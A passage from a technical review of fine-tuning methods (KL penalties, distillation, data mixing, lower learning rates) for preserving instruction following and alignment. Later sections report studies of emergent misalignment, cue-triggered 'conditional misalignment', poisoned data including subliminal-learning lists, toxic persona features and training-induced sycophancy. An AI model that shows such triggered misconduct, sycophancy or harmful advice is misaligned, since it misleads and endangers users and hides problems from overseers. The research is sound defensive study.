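log p_student(xₜ | prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(xₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gave it 0.02, the penalty is log 40, or about 3.7. If both gave it 0.8, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's own text is called the reverse KL divergence, and it is zero only when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher.

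Distillation corrects mistakes that chat data can't. The original model wrote every response in the chat data in full, so the student never practices continuing from a bad start of its own. If document training has taught the student to stop after one sentence, for example, it will stop too early during distillation. The teacher will give that early ending a low probability, and the penalty will apply to the exact token that ended the response.

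Distillation raised the IFEval score to 83%, two points below the original 85%. On a test of 541 prompts, that gap could be chance. Knowledge of the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%, although this stage used no documents. Presumably, the model had already learned some facts that it was failing to express in its answers.

The experiment used much more data than the developer has. Thinking Machines don't say how many documents or chat examples they used, but they describe sampling a "large-scale" chat dataset, which means far more than a few hundred conversations. Their new material also consisted of raw documents rather than prompts with responses. At the same 30% share, a developer with 1,000 task examples would add 429 chat examples, and the experiment doesn't show whether that few would have the same effect.

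### What 1% of pretraining data preserves

A much smaller share seems to be enough in Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five base models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. They then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, such as scientific papers, emails and computer code, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each. Pretraining data made up between 0% and 5% of the mixture. They measured forgetting by the pretraining loss, which is how poorly the model predicts web text like that of its pretraining. After fine-tuning, it closely followed

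L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

where D is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining data in the mixture. A, B, α, β and E are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with more fine-tuning data and decreases in a larger model.

The factor (1 + B·p) multiplies the size of the model, so mixing in pretraining data reduces forgetting as much as a larger model would. For computer code, B is 1,512 and α is 0.61. With 1% pretraining data (p = 0.01), the factor is about 16, and the middle term of the formula shrinks to less than a fifth of its value without mixing. For Wikipedia text, which is more like the pretraining data, the same 1% only halves that term. The formula was accurate to within about 0.5% on average. Performance on the new text hardly depended on p.

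The 1% is a share of all the text the model is trained on, counting repeats, not of the fine-tuning set. In one run, it came to about 600,000 tokens by the time the model did best on the new text. A thousand database queries of 40 tokens each contain only 40,000 tokens. A smaller task set would need less pretraining data because training would end sooner.

Preserving a model's pretraining loss also doesn't guarantee that it keeps its behavior. These base models had no instruction-following or refusal behavior to lose, and an aligned model could lose everything it learned in post-training and still have a low pretraining loss.

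Substitute pretraining text can even make forgetting worse. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so they mixed in Olmo 3's instead and trained on it in the ordinary way. The model lost more general knowledge than it did with no mixed-in data. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text as well as Verilog.

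### Why a model's own answers disturb it less

The harm from unfamiliar text follows from how SFT works. Suppose the model gives each possible next token v the probability p(v), and the training text continues with token w. The update pushes the model's internal score for v in proportion to

(1 if v = w, otherwise 0) − p(v)

If the model wrote the text, w equals v with probability p(v), so the average push is p(v) − p(v) = 0. Individual pushes are random and largely cancel. With another writer's text they don't cancel, because that writer consistently uses some words to which the model gives low probability, and training shifts the model towards those word choices.

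Wu and colleagues tested this on their 374 Python problems by changing the source of the solutions. In one version, the model generated up to 32 solutions per problem and they kept correct ones. In another, it reworded the reference solutions. They measured how unpredictable each set was by its perplexity under the original model, which for a single token is 1 divided by the token's probability. The table gives relative changes for Llama 3 8B. The other tasks are mathematics, science questions and database queries.

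| Training solutions | Average perplexity | Coding test | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 4.83 | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| Reworded by the model | 1.69 | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Written by the model | 1.16 | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| Reference solutions, surprising tokens masked | – | +3.2% | −0.2% |

In the last row, the input still included the full reference solutions, but the loss excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), roughly a fifth to a quarter of all tokens. Masking these tokens worked about as well as training on the model's own solutions, so low-probability tokens seem to cause much of the damage.

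On Gemma, ordinary training lowered performance on other tasks by 38.2%. Masking a random quarter of the tokens cut this loss to 8.6%, and masking the most surprising tokens removed it. Most of the benefit therefore came from masking any tokens at all, which suggests that the unmasked run was unusually harsh.

Masking also fails when the surprising tokens are what the model needs to learn. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 53.5% to 83.5% but lowered its IFEval score by 9.4 points. With masking, the IFEval score didn't fall, but accuracy on the facts reached only 53.8%. A company's query format has the same problem, since masking would remove the unusual keywords the model needs to learn.

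### Whose answers to put in the chat data

The model doesn't need to learn anything new from chat data, so using its own answers there doesn't have this drawback. Shi, Kou and Zhou compared the model's own answers with answers from other sources, using 9,600 general prompts that covered instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. They mixed these chat examples one to one with the new facts and gave each a quarter of the weight of a task example in the loss, which is equivalent to a mixing ratio of 20%. The table shows averages over the three models and two sets of facts.

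| Mixed-in data | Change in IFEval | Average loss on five general tests | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 points | 28.1 points | 15.2 points |
| General prompts with the dataset's answers | −7.4 points | 7.5 points | 15.7 points |
| The same prompts with the model's own answers | −4.0 points | 3.1 points | 15.0 points |

Mixing in chat data prevented most of the damage without noticeably slowing the learning of new facts, whether the answers came from the dataset or from the model itself. Using the model's own answers more than halved the remaining damage. The dataset's answers especially harmed one model, SmolLM3, whose MMLU score fell by 18.2 points in one setting and 12.3 in the other.

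Shi, Kou and Zhou also tried a KL penalty in place of ordinary training on the same answers. This preserved slightly more instruction following, with a loss of 2.6 points on IFEval. When they applied the penalty to text that the model had written without a user's prompt or chat formatting, the IFEval score fell by 14.2 points. This supports using conversations rather than pretraining-style text to preserve how a model behaves in conversation. They didn't test safety.

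The chat answers should come from the same model that the developer will fine-tune. Thinking Machines found that Qwen3-8B kept its chat abilities better when trained on its own answers than on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. A stronger model's answers may be better, but training on them still means training on another model's text.

### When self-generated data stop being the model's own

A model's saved answers match what it would write only at the start of training, because its outputs shift as the weights change. Thinking Machines ran SFT on Qwen3-32B using only its own unedited responses, and its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. They suggest that random differences between small batches first moved the model slightly, after which the fixed dataset no longer matched it and the errors built up.

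Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) found a larger effect when the self-generated answers were the task data. They had Llama and Qwen chat models attempt a new task, kept only the correct answers and trained on those for two epochs. The models still forgot severely on other tests, including two sets of harmful requests. When the models instead wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, they reached similar accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting.

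This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' good results from a single set of self-written solutions. Keeping only correct answers makes the training updates point in a consistent direction, so they no longer cancel out. Chen and colleagues also used a high learning rate by default, and a lower rate reduced forgetting but left the models worse at the new task. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise reports more forgetting from SFT on saved answers than from training on continually renewed ones.

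One set of saved answers is probably enough for chat data in a short run. Shi, Kou and Zhou trained their models for a single pass over saved answers, and the models lost 4 points on IFEval. Refreshing the answers matters more in a run with many epochs.

### What is known about small fine-tuning sets

No one seems to have published a comparison of IFEval scores with and without chat data after fine-tuning on fewer than 2,000 task examples. Wu and colleagues measured IFEval after training on 374 examples, but without chat data. The score fell by about 5 points for Llama and rose by more than 2 for Gemma. Developers therefore have to extrapolate from larger experiments.

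With 1,000 task examples, the 20% ratio that worked for Shi, Kou and Zhou means 250 chat examples, which may be too few to cover enough kinds of instruction. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a full instruction dataset consistently did better on IFEval than models trained on smaller, higher-quality selections from it, so varied prompts probably help more than polished ones.

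Chat answers also tend to be long. If 250 of them average 340 tokens and 1,000 database queries average 40, the chat data make up 68% of the response tokens. The model could then learn the new skill more slowly if every token counts equally in the loss. Shi, Kou and Zhou avoided this by first averaging the loss within each answer.

Fine-tuning on chat data chosen to improve instruction following can still make it worse. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to choose up to 5,000 examples from a pool of 50,000, drawn from Tulu 3, to raise the IFEval score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. The agent tried many ways of choosing examples over 15 rounds, but every fine-tuned model scored below the original's 47.3%. In its notes, the agent attributed this to training settings that were too aggressive for a model already good at the task. The answers in the training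 examples were also not written by the Qwen model itself.

The agent took about eight rounds to notice because it had been testing on only 50 prompts. An early score of 52% had looked like an improvement on 48%, but the standard error was about 7 points. With all 541 prompts, it was about 2 points. A developer comparing mixtures needs the full test, and can also easily check the typical length of answers to ordinary requests, which changed sharply in the runs where instruction following collapsed.

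## Mixing in alignment data compared with limiting how far the model changes

Mixing in alignment data changes what a model trains on. The alternative is to keep the task data as it is and limit how much training changes the model, either by penalizing departures from its original behavior or by training it more gently. Studies comparing the two approaches reach different conclusions about which is better, partly because some apply the penalty to alignment prompts and others to the task data.

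### How a KL penalty differs from imitation

A KL penalty uses the original model as a reference. The training program runs each alignment prompt x through both the original model and the model in training, and adds the difference between their output probabilities to the loss:

L = L_task + β · average over x of KL(P_new(· | x) ‖ P_original(· | x))

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. At each position in a response, the KL term is the sum, over every possible next token v, of

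P_new(v) · log(P_new(v) / P_original(v))

Suppose the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the alignment example contains the second. Ordinary training on that example raises the score of the second word and lowers the other two, even if the model hasn't changed. The penalty has no effect until the probabilities move. If training on the task shifts them to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.77, and it pushes all three back toward their original values.

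Imitation therefore teaches one sampled answer, while the penalty preserves the whole set of answers the original model might have given, including its mistakes. With the penalty, the alignment responses only supply text for comparing the two models, so their quality matters less.

### Seven ways to protect alignment with little data

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven methods, using an alignment set less than a quarter the size of the training data:

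- **Mixing.** Train on task and alignment examples together, in some runs with extra weight on the alignment examples.
- **KL penalty.** Use the loss above, with the penalty on the alignment data.
- **Representation constraint.** Penalize changes in the model's internal states, at every layer, as it processes the alignment data.
- **Gradient projection.** Before each update, remove the part of the task gradient that points along the alignment gradient.
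- **SafeLoRA.** Project the LoRA update onto directions derived from the difference between the base and aligned models' weights.
- **DPO.** Train on pairs of better and worse alignment responses alongside the task.
- **O-LoRA.** Train separate LoRA matrices for the task and for alignment, and penalize overlap between them.

Gradient projection replaces the task gradient g_T with

g_T − (g_T · g_A / ‖g_A‖²) · g_A

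where g_A is the gradient of the loss on the alignment data. To a first approximation, a small step in the remaining direction leaves the alignment loss unchanged.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. As a stand-in for a narrow skill, they wanted the model to learn to give bad advice on medical questions only. Their alignment data consisted of about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. GPT-4.1 nano scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any score below 80 as misaligned because the original model never scored lower.

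They plotted how well each model learned the medical behavior against how often it gave aligned answers elsewhere. Varying a method's strength produced a curve, and better methods had curves closer to the corner where both scores are high. Plain mixing slightly reduced general alignment. Giving the alignment examples extra weight improved general alignment, but the model then learned the medical behavior less well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of the two scores, although both still involved a trade-off. Results varied little between runs.

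A separate project, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, supports the result for the KL penalty. Models trained with the penalty gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally.

### Correct answers that taught sycophancy

The second experiment is closer to the developer's situation because every training answer was correct. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it on greatest common divisor (GCD) problems. Some prompts only posed a problem. In others, the user also proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation.

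The model got better at these problems and at related remainder problems that the training data never mentioned. It also became sycophantic, confirming users' wrong answers to questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The sycophancy was strongest in mathematics but also appeared in questions about capital cities and medicine.

The researchers used examples of correcting users who had named the wrong capital city as alignment data. The KL penalty and the representation constraint looked promising, and gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and low sycophancy. The ranking is uncertain because the error bars were wide even with six training runs per method. SafeLoRA did badly, perhaps because the difference between a base and an aligned model captures refusals but not resistance to sycophancy, and post-training may even weaken that resistance.

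The subject of the alignment data also mattered. Only corrections of wrong GCD answers prevented sycophancy about GCD problems, so a better training method still needs examples that cover the right situations.

A toy task showed the same problem more clearly. The researchers taught a Gemma model to choose a color from a point's position and an accompanying word. They then taught it a different rule for words about positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Mixing in examples with one other word, such as a food, usually fixed the model's answers only for that word. Mixing in examples with five words from one category often began to fix its answers for other categories too, but rarely did so when the five words were about negative emotions. A developer who tests only the situations covered by the alignment data would miss this failure.

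### Was the comparison fair to mixing?

A commenter on *Selective Generalization* was surprised that the KL penalty did so much better than mixing. The commenter argued that if the original model had written the alignment responses, the penalty should have much the same effect as mixing in a larger share of alignment data. One of the researchers replied that the responses came from a preference dataset, not from the model, and that some of the preferred responses were better than the rejected ones but still not well aligned. Unlike the penalty, mixing taught the model to imitate these flawed responses.

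Training a model to imitate responses it generated itself, as in Fang and colleagues' unedited mixtures, also keeps it close to its original behavior, although imitation measures divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty. The penalty's main remaining advantage would be precision, since it uses the probability of every possible token at each position, while imitation uses only the token the model sampled.

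The gap between the two methods would therefore probably shrink. It was already small when Shi, Kou and Zhou used a model's own chat answers for both. Better data from another source might also have helped, since Azarbal and colleagues report in an appendix that mixing in a more varied safety dataset worked better than mixing in the original one. Their main result shows that a small, flawed alignment set can fail when mixed in, but it doesn't show that mixing is generally the weaker method.

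### A penalty on the task data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that mixing in alignment data worked much better than limiting how far the model changes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 examples of each. In some runs they added harmless general examples from WildGuardMix. In others they applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, but they computed it on the bad answers themselves.

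The table shows averages over the four subjects. The mixing runs used one general example for every 20 task examples, or r = 4.8%.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty on the task data | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Random general examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
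| Random prompts, model's own answers | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |
| Selected general examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The last column measures how well the model learned the narrow behavior, which an ideal method would keep while preventing its spread. Mixing came close to doing both. The penalty prevented the spread about as well but cut the narrow behavior nearly in half. Reducing the penalty's weight to 0.03 restored most of the narrow behavior (34.4%), but misaligned answers to general questions rose to 10.7%.

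The self-generated answers, which are relevant to the commenter's objection, reduced misalignment no more than the dataset's answers did, but they kept the model more coherent. When the added data were half the size of the task data, 13.3% of the model's general answers were incoherent after training with self-generated examples, compared with 26.4% after training with the dataset's. Self-generated answers may therefore mainly reduce the side effects of mixing.

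To select examples, Kaczér and colleagues first trained several deliberately misaligned models on other subjects. They then scored each candidate by

(average loss under the misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score means that the aligned model finds the answer natural and the misaligned models don't. Many top candidates were refusals, which made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so the researchers removed them. By their estimate, scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 80 hours for 100 fine-tuning runs. That suits a company that offers fine-tuning to many customers better than a developer with one small dataset.

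Mixing was less effective on the 32-billion-parameter model. Mixing in random examples at the same ratio reduced misalignment from 30.3% to 5.2%, while the penalty reduced it to 2.8%. Mixing in ten times as many examples reduced it to 1.0%. Each score in these comparisons comes from a single training run.

The 270 general examples that worked for Kaczér and colleagues are slightly fewer than the 300 or so that failed for Azarbal and colleagues. The difference may be due to data quality or to scoring. Kaczér and colleagues used the usual threshold of 30 instead of 80, so an answer that scored 50 would count as misaligned only in the other study. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines this disagreement on Qwen2.5 models and reports that no single property of the mixed-in data explains it. Much of the disagreement came from the short questions in the standard test,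 and longer prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment.

### What the penalty costs in learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tested harmless tasks, including one that swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 30% and 38%, and mixing in random general examples gave almost the same results. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, no better than before training.

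The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew. Accuracy rose from 0% to 44.6% with the penalty, 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 40.9% with mixing. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the penalty reduced accuracy slightly, from 90.7% to 87.7%, while mixing gave 91.3%.

A penalty on the task data seems most harmful when the task contradicts something the model already does confidently, as a query format could by giving a familiar keyword a new meaning. Still, the formula doesn't explain a complete failure. If both terms are averages per token, learning a very improbable token lowers the task loss about ten times as much as it raises a penalty with a weight of 0.1. The training code may have scaled the terms differently, so developers should test several weights instead of copying one from a paper.

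The penalty's protection may also be temporary. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes broad misalignment as a more stable and efficient solution than narrow misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues report that, in the same research, misalignment spread after only a little further training without the penalty.

Another method in the comparison, preventive steering, adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal states during training so that training moves the weights less in that direction. It reduced general misalignment in the smaller model to 0.8%. But during reinforcement learning, steering at the same strength lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% to 38.3%.

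### Six objectives at small and large budgets

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, used harmless tasks throughout. They compared six training objectives with the same LoRA settings:

- ordinary SFT;
- SFT with a KL penalty;
- DPO;
- ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference for safe responses over unsafe ones;
- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a "safe" or "unsafe" tag before each prompt;
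- inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts.

None of these mixes ordinary alignment examples into the task data. But DPO and ORPO used unsafe responses as examples of what to avoid, which is safety information that SFT lacked.

The training budgets ran from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. After each run, the researchers gave the model harmful requests using five kinds of jailbreak prompt. They also asked it questions that measure narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

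At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the choice of training objective made little difference to safety. It mattered more from 200,000 tokens upward, when models trained with SFT or DPO generally became easier to attack. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K training, a Llama 3.1 model trained with ORPO gave harmful responses to 8.7% of the attacks and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 9.3% and 73.5%.

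Vennemeyer and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that KL penalties substantially reduce vulnerability. Across all budgets and attacks on the GSM8K models, the average harmful-response rate was 11.5% with the penalty, 8.5% with SFT and 6.8% with ORPO. On the other three tasks, the rates for all six objectives were within two percentage points of one another.

The KL penalty did better on personality traits. SFT increased the undesirable traits at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, while ORPO and the KL penalty produced no measurable change. A penalty can evidently keep a model's self-description stable without making the model harder to jailbreak.

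One epoch on the developer's thousand short queries (about 40,000 tokens, excluding prompts) would fall in the range where the objective hardly mattered, but five epochs would reach the range where differences appeared. This applies only to moderate settings like the study's, which used LoRA and a learning rate of 0.00002, and not to full fine-tuning as harsh as Guo and colleagues'.

### Smaller steps

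The simplest way to limit how far the model changes is to lower the learning rate. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on about 10,000 medical calculations. They measured general ability by the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and a coding test.

| Method | Rate 0.000001: medical | Rate 0.000001: general | Rate 0.000005: medical | Rate 0.000005: general |
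|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 50.6% | 69.7% | 55.5% | 39.5% |
| Averaging the old and new weights | 19.8% | 72.7% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Less weight on improbable tokens | 50.1% | 71.7% | 54.2% | 50.2% |

With ordinary SFT, the lower learning rate reduced the medical task score by 2.4 points but kept general ability 31 points higher than the higher rate did. The extra methods added little at the lower rate. At the higher rate, reducing the weight of improbable tokens recovered 12 points of general ability but slightly lowered the medical score.

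Lin and colleagues explain the result with an upper bound on the loss of general ability. For a given improvement Δ on the task and a step size λ, it is

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so they can reduce the guaranteed maximum damage without bringing it to zero. The theory also implies that training data with fewer improbable tokens tolerate larger steps. In a product-classification task, models trained only on short labels did about as well at the higher rate as at the lower one. Short database queries might tolerate a higher rate too, unless they contain many unfamiliar keywords.

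The token-weighting method multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the model's current probability for the token and τ controls how strongly the method favors easy tokens. A token's weight rises as the model learns it, so unfamiliar keywords have a better chance of being learned than if they were permanently masked. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) also adjusts token weights, giving less weight to tokens at positions where the model is already confident about what comes next. That could make the model slower to learn a new meaning for an old keyword.

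In the same comparison, LoRA reached only 18.1% on the medical task at the lower learning rate. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that LoRA is a poor choice.

Lin and colleagues didn't measure refusals or over-refusal, though Qi and colleagues found earlier that higher learning rates generally weakened safety. Lin and colleagues' training set was also ten times the size of the developer's. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a thousand examples might not teach the new format within a few epochs.

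### Choosing and combining the methods

Gentler training is the best first step because it needs no extra data. The developer can lower the learning rate until the task score starts to drop, then use the lowest rate that still teaches the skill. If the model still refuses harmful requests and follows instructions, the developer may not need to do anything else.

Mixing is better when the original model's behavior needs to be improved as well as preserved. A penalty on change would keep the model close to its old answers, including the unsafe ones that Fang and colleagues replaced with refusals. Mixing is also more practical when a developer fine-tunes through a company's online service and can change the data but not the loss.

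A KL penalty makes most sense when the developer controls the training code, trusts the original model's behavior, and has varied prompts but no good responses for them. The penalty should apply to the alignment prompts, not the task data, especially if the new skill conflicts with the model's existing behavior.

Researchers have tested only a few combinations of methods. Lin and colleagues paired a low learning rate with weight penalties, weight averaging and token weighting, and Thinking Machines followed mixing with on-policy distillation. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), combining inoculation prompting with mixed-in examples of the model reporting on itself reduced misalignment that GPT-4.1 showed only under certain cues. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) links this problem to several common remedies.

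Neither Azarbal et al. nor Kaczér et al. trained a model with both mixing and a KL penalty. The two methods could plausibly complement each other. A developer could mix in corrected responses to prompts where the original model behaves badly and apply the penalty on prompts where it behaves well.

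## Misbehaviour that mixing hides or strengthens

A developer may not notice that some of the task data are bad. For example, 200 of the 1,000 database queries might paste a user's text straight into a command, which lets an attacker run their own commands. Training on insecure code can cause broad misconduct on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Mixing in good data often brings such a model close to a perfect score on the standard questions. But in several experiments the misconduct came back when a prompt resembled the bad examples, and in a few, adding good data made the misconduct worse.

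### How much bad data it takes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One set contained insecure code. The others contained wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with an obvious and a subtle version for each subject. Every set caused broad misalignment on 44 test questions. For example, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones.

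A further experiment mixed good and bad answers on the same subject, keeping the total at 6,000. With health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only once 75% of the answers were bad, and it was still mild. On this evidence, 200 insecure queries in 1,000 (20%) would cause no visible misalignment.

The model's internal state changed much earlier. To find out what fine-tuning had altered, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal state as a few active "features" from a set of 2.1 million, many of which people can interpret. They took the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions rose most after training on bad data, added each one to the original GPT-4o's internal state, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment.

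The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire.

These features suggest why fine-tuning on bad answers in one area changes a model's behaviour in others. Pretraining text contains many characters who would give bad advice. Strengthening one of them lowers the loss by making the bad training answers more probable, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Changing a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%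 in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the origin of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

When only 5% of the answers in the mixtures were bad, the toxic persona feature was already much more active for both code and health, although the misalignment score was still zero. Either the feature is a harmless early sign, or the test questions missed some misalignment.

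Spreading the bad examples over more subjects doesn't seem to weaken their effect. In experiments on one model, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that a fixed quantity of bad data had a stronger effect when it covered more topics. The paper also traces the misconduct to directions in the model that existed before fine-tuning.

### How few good examples reverse it

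Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the GPT-4o model that they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned it on secure code in batches of four. After 35 updates, the misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Thirty-five batches of four make 140 examples, although the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of updates.

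The repair was less complete than these scores suggest. On a broader set of questions, some kinds of misconduct were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from another subject apparently suppressed the general misconduct more than they suppressed the insecure coding that had caused it.

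### Clean on ordinary questions, misaligned on familiar ones

*Conditional misalignment* tested whether such remedies remove the misbehaviour or only make it harder to find. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data, which paired user prompts from a public dataset with answers from GPT-4.1. They varied the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one epoch, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

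They asked each model the eight standard emergent-misalignment questions twice, first with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string. The system prompt makes the conversation look a little more like the insecure code data, without requesting anything harmful.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o: ordinary prompt | GPT-4o: coding prompt | GPT-4.1: ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1: coding prompt |
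|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who ran only the ordinary version of the test would have passed a GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code. Cutting that share to 20% barely reduced misalignment on the coding version, and some remained even at 5%. Wang's persona feature also became more active at 5%, so it may have been detecting misconduct that needed a cue to appear.

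The cue doesn't have to be exact. Putting the question inside a web application's code also raised the rate, as did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though less. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1 with insecure code and bad advice about computer security. For the bad advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

This dependence on cues also occurs without mixing. In the original work on emergent misalignment, which used no good data, GPT-4o's misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding. The researchers suggest that training on bad data lowers the loss both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching tendencies tied to particular features of the prompt, such as a code template. Mixing in ordinary conversations counteracts the general shift but has much less effect on the tendencies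 tied to code, presumably because few of those conversations resemble code.

One might respond to that explanation by mixing in good data of the same kind as the bad. A second experiment tried something close to this, using a pool of 3,000 fish or seafood recipes and 3,000 other recipes. All the fish or seafood recipes contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves, and all the others were safe. Poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each model's training set. The researchers then asked the models the standard questions and maritime-themed versions of them.

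At 20%, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and scored as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user asked about choosing guests for a seafood dinner. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions even at 10%, so mixing can't be relied on to suppress the general misbehaviour either.

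Kaczér and colleagues' mixtures removed most misaligned answers to general questions, but that result now looks less reassuring. Their models still misbehaved on the subject of the training data, and questions that resembled that data but covered other subjects could plausibly have brought out more misbehaviour.

### Good data added afterwards

The same researchers also trained models on insecure code first and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good chat examples. After 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often, and most of them were to two of the eight questions. The original model's rate was zero.

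*Conditional misalignment* presents this as a failure of the remedy. Strictly, it is, but 0.41% is roughly ten answers in 2,400, while the mixtures produced 22% or more with the same prompt. If the insecure code set had its usual 6,000 examples, it made up 37.5% of the data across the two stages, well within the range of shares that did badly when mixed. Training on good data last therefore seems to work much better than shuffling it in, at least with this much good data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the amount.

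DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment under the coding prompt even after training on about 43,000 good examples. The pattern was the same when Alpaca prompts with GPT-4.1's answers replaced the chat data.

### When good data make a bad lesson stronger

In all these experiments, the bad data had a large effect on their own, and adding good data reduced it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where the bad data had almost no effect until the researchers added good data. They call examples that carry an unwanted trait "poisoned" and the rest "clean", though the trait in their main experiment, answering in German, is harmless.

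In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was told to respond only in German and then asked to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but another copy of the model trained on such text can still pick up a trait through statistical patterns that people don't notice, an effect known as subliminal learning. The clean examples were lists that the model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

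A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was called Michael. When 100,000 clean lists were added to the training data, the model answered users called Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the poisoned lists alone still produced no German after as many updates as the largest mixture received. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists never produced German answers more than 4% of the time.

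With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% was poisoned. The height of the peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs gave 36.7% at the same share.

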